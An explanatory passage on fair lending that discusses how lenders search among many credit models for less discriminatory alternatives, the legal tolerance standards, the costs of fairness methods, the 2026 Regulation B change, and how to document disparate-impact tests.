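A lender can build many models and choose among them instead of repairing one characteristic. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some of which affect a protected group less than others. Some firms told Black and colleagues that they build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. They keep the models that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best, then choose the one with the smallest gap between groups.

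Suppose the best candidate has an AUC of 0.700 and a gap in approval rates of 11 points. A second has an AUC of 0.695 and a gap of 7 points, and a third has an AUC of 0.680 and a gap of 4 points. A lender that tolerates a 1 percent loss in AUC will accept any model with an AUC of at least 0.693 and choose the second. A lender that tolerates no loss will keep the first, and can still report that it carried out a search.

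The law has never specified the right tolerance. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) found that courts and regulators have variously asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", is "approximately equally effective", or serves the same purpose. The second model might fail the "equally effective" standard but pass the other two. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that courts have accepted alternatives that involve some administrative expense.

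Firms are more comfortable with a search than with training on race because a search uses group data only to compare finished models. But the difference between the two can be small. One bank gave its model builders a tool that measured bias without showing them anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it because, a lawyer there explained, someone who ran it 150 times could effectively extract the demographic information.

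The smallest gap between groups found in a search of thousands of candidate models is partly luck, so the lender should measure it again on applicants whose data the search didn't use. Two models with the same accuracy may also approve different people. If each approves 600 of 1,000 applicants but both approve only 550 of the same people, then 100 people's results depend on which model the lender picks. A model with a smaller gap between groups may still treat similar applicants differently, so the lender has to repeat the pairwise comparison.

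### What fairer models cost

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann compared eight ways of making a credit model fairer on seven datasets, with applicants under 25 as the protected group. They measured fairness by how far the model's error rates differed between the age groups. The table shows four of the methods, with changes relative to an ordinary model.

| Method | AUC | Profit | Improvement in fairness |
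|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight past borrowers before training | −3.2% | −23.0% | 61.2% |
| Alter inputs so that the groups look alike | +0.8% | −10.6% | 4.5% |
| Penalise dependence on age during training | +0.4% | −4.3% | 9.4% |
| Change decisions close to the cutoff | −8.6% | −30.7% | 74.6% |

Two of the methods slightly raised the AUC but reduced profit. A lender that judges a repair by AUC alone, as Sharma and Lam did, may therefore miss much of the lost profit. The second and fourth methods also use each applicant's group when they alter the inputs or decisions, which would be disparate treatment if a US lender did it by race.

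Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination at a fairly low cost. Cutting the difference in error rates to below 20 percentage points cost an average of 4.9 percent of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35 percent. But a difference just under 20 points is still large, and it is hard to see why a lender should stop there. The results are better evidence that the cost rises steeply as the difference shrinks than that any particular difference is reasonable.

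### The search after the 2026 rule

Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B gave lenders a reason to search for alternatives with less unequal effects. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the standard, under which a practice with unequal effects had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well by "means that are less disparate in their impact". The regulation no longer includes the effects test, so it no longer requires this.

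The loss of supervision for disparate impact may matter more than the change in liability. A lawyer at one bank told Black and colleagues that the bank searched for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination, and only secondarily because of lawsuits. Venable reports that the CFPB has stopped using disparate impact in both examinations and enforcement. Lenders will therefore probably search less often, except where they can still face disparate-impact claims, as they can over mortgages.

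### A file that another person can check

When a model showed a disparate impact, many lenders wrote a memo to justify it. A consultant told Black and colleagues that the memo typically described the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, and explained why the lender had adopted or rejected any alternative. An engineer observed that many institutions mainly wanted to show the regulator a credible search, which is a different aim from finding a better model. Such documentation is more useful if someone who disagrees with the lender can use it to repeat the work.

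In the file, next to the reason for each input, the lender should record whether it treated the input as essential, disputed or excluded. For each proxy test, it should record the threshold, the size of the regions, the source of the data on group membership, and the result for all the inputs together. It should also record the scales, weights and tolerance used for the distance, because a reader can't interpret a count of violations without them. When it repairs the model, the lender should record how many candidate versions it tried and which ones it rejected, and repeat the earlier tests on the version it chose.

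The most useful page may be the one showing how the verdict depends on the disputed attributes. For example, a lender could compare pairs of one majority and one minority applicant, and count the violations with different attributes included in the distance.

| Disputed attributes in the distance | Violations | Minority applicant did worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Length of credit history | 270 | 214 (79%) |
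| School attended | 240 | 182 (76%) |
| Postcode | 90 | 47 (52%) |
| All three | 60 | 30 (50%) |

Treating postcode as essential removes 210 violations and nearly all of the imbalance between the groups, but the choice matters little here for length of history. A reviewer therefore knows to start with the lender's reasons for including postcode.

The lender does not have to test every combination of disputed attributes, of which there are eight for three attributes and 1,024 for ten. As long as the other weights and the tolerance stay fixed, the number of violations for any combination lies between those in the first and last rows, because adding an attribute never reduces a distance. A lender with no violations in the first row can leave the disputes unresolved, at least for this test. The 60 pairs in the last row break the rule even when every disputed attribute counts in the lender's favour,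 so the lender should correct them first.
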